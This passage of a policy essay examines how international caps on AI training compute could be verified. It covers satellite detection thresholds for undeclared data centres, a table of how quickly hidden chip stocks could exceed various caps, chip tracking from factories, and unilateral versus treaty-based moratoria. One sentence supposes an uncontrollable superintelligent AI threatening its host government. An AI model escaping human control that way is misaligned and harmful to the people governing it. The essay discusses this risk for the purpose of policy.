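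An AI rule equivalent to the nuclear exemption for submarine fuel would let an army declare 10,000 chips for a use such as analysing drone footage, and then keep inspectors away from them. This would be far riskier than the nuclear one, because turning submarine fuel into a bomb requires removing it from the reactor and processing it, whereas 10,000 H100s could perform 10²⁴ FLOP in three days and then go back to analysing footage. Managed access suits AI better because inspectors still visit the site.

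AI inspectors have no equivalent of a chemical test, because an illegal training run leaves no residue on a chip. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) makes a related comparison with the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987. Inspectors under that treaty could use physical measurements to tell a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked the same, but researchers have no comparable way to detect a dangerous AI system before it causes harm. This is a serious objection to rules about what a model can do, but a weaker one to a cap on computation, because inspectors can at least count chips and measure their power use.

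### How large an undeclared site could be

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that outsiders can mostly detect facilities above about 10 MW, or 10,000 H100-equivalents, when nobody is trying to hide them. Detection becomes much less reliable below that size. They cannot rule out that a government could conceal a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think the upper end of that range would be difficult.

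The 10 MW figure rests on a single analysis, in which the AI researcher Joshua Clymer tested whether software could recognise data centres in satellite images. The software identified every facility in the sample above 10 MW and missed every one below, but the sample included only four of these smaller facilities, of 0.5 to 3.2 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that this doesn't establish the smallest size anyone could detect, and that intelligence agencies may do better than researchers who rely on public information. They regard their conclusions about deliberate concealment as especially uncertain.

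Sales figures give a rough upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace the owners of all but about a million of the H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025. A real cluster would probably be far smaller than that, because the untraced chips are unlikely to have a single owner.

How much a hidden site matters depends on the cap it would have to exceed. The table's figures are for H100s running at an assumed 40% of their 16-bit peak.

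| Undeclared chips | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to 10²⁵ FLOP | Time to 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5 years | 50 years | About 5,000 years |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 289 days | 79 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 289 days |

A cap of 10²⁷ is therefore much easier to enforce against secret projects than a cap of 10²⁴. A government that hid 10,000 chips would need eight years to exceed the higher cap, and by then the chips would be badly out of date. But the higher cap permits models as large as today's best. The lower cap would stop frontier development in every declared facility, but a hidden site too small for satellites to find reliably could exceed it within a month. The site would still not be at the frontier, since DeepSeek's V3 took three times as much compute as the lower cap allows. A secret programme would become a serious rival only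 if it ran for longer or found better methods.

### Tracking chips instead of buildings

Scher and Thiergart propose tracking AI chips from the factory, with searches for secret buildings as a supplement. They expect better distributed training to let separate data centres work together on one model, so even fairly small sites could matter. A site with 5,000 H100s draws about 6 MW, which makes it too small to detect reliably.

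Inspectors who looked for buildings would also end up at many data centres that don't do AI work. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that more than 80% of the electricity data centres used in 2024 went to work other than AI. Some of those sites run governments' classified networks, so inspecting them would cause disputes and reveal nothing useful. The agreement would regulate chips, and fewer than 20 factories make the advanced ones.

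Inspectors could check how many chips an army had declared without entering a base, by comparing the declaration with a sample of suppliers' records. Scher and colleagues expect that even classified programmes bought most of their chips through suppliers who kept such records. If a supplier had delivered 30,000 chips and the army had declared 20,000, inspectors could ask the army to account for the other 10,000.

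Tracking works much better for new chips than for the millions already sold, because nobody kept a central register of the old ones. Governments would have to trace them through sales records, compulsory declarations and interviews. Scher and colleagues reject the idea of monitoring only new chips and waiting for the old ones to become insignificant. A hidden stock large enough for an illegal run would be dangerous however many monitored chips existed elsewhere. Koopmanschap and Barten note, however, that if governments tracked all new production, they would need to search for hidden stocks mainly at the start.

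### Which should come first, national limits or an agreement?

ControlAI, the campaign group that opposes a US ban on new data centres, proposes an international agreement instead. Leahy and Alfour call a national ban "unilateral disarmament", because computing power also supports science, the economy and the armed forces. They argue that if the United States stopped building, China would have no reason to stop too. Under their proposal, the agreement's restrictions would take effect only once a "critical mass" of countries had joined, so none would have to trust the others to follow its example. They do not say how many countries that means or which ones.

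Leahy and Alfour think a country should ban superintelligence itself even if it acts alone, since an uncontrollable AI would threaten the government that hosted it. They reserve conditional agreements for what they call precursors, such as chips and today's AI systems. Countries could face sanctions or export controls for breaking the rules, for example by building data centres above an agreed level or relying too heavily on general-purpose AI in military command.

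The American pause proposed in S.4214, the national moratorium bill, could start and end without action by any other country. That makes sense for several of the bill's aims, because a new data centre can raise electricity bills in Ohio whatever China does, but a unilateral pause is less suited to preventing superintelligence. Scher and colleagues estimate that it would gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. The gain might be longer, since Chinese developers would have fewer new American models to learn from. By the same estimate, even an agreement between the United States and China would probably gain only a couple of years unless the two countries enforced it worldwide.

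Both approaches have some historical support. President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969 without waiting for the Soviet Union, and a treaty banning such weapons opened for signature in 1972. But the treaty had no inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its own programme after signing. Conditional restrictions can fail in another way. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 cannot take effect until 44 named countries have ratified it, and several still haven't. If ControlAI's critical mass had to include both the United States and China, either could delay the restrictions indefinitely by staying out.

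Scher and colleagues also describe a gradual route to their full agreement. The United States and China would first track their own chips, exchange limited information and develop verification methods. They would later tell each other where their data centres were and give notice of large training runs, and only then negotiate binding caps. Governments could start domestic tracking now without giving up any computing power, which would avoid most of ControlAI's objections to acting alone. But tracking would not slow anyone down during the talks, and the number of chips to find would keep growing.
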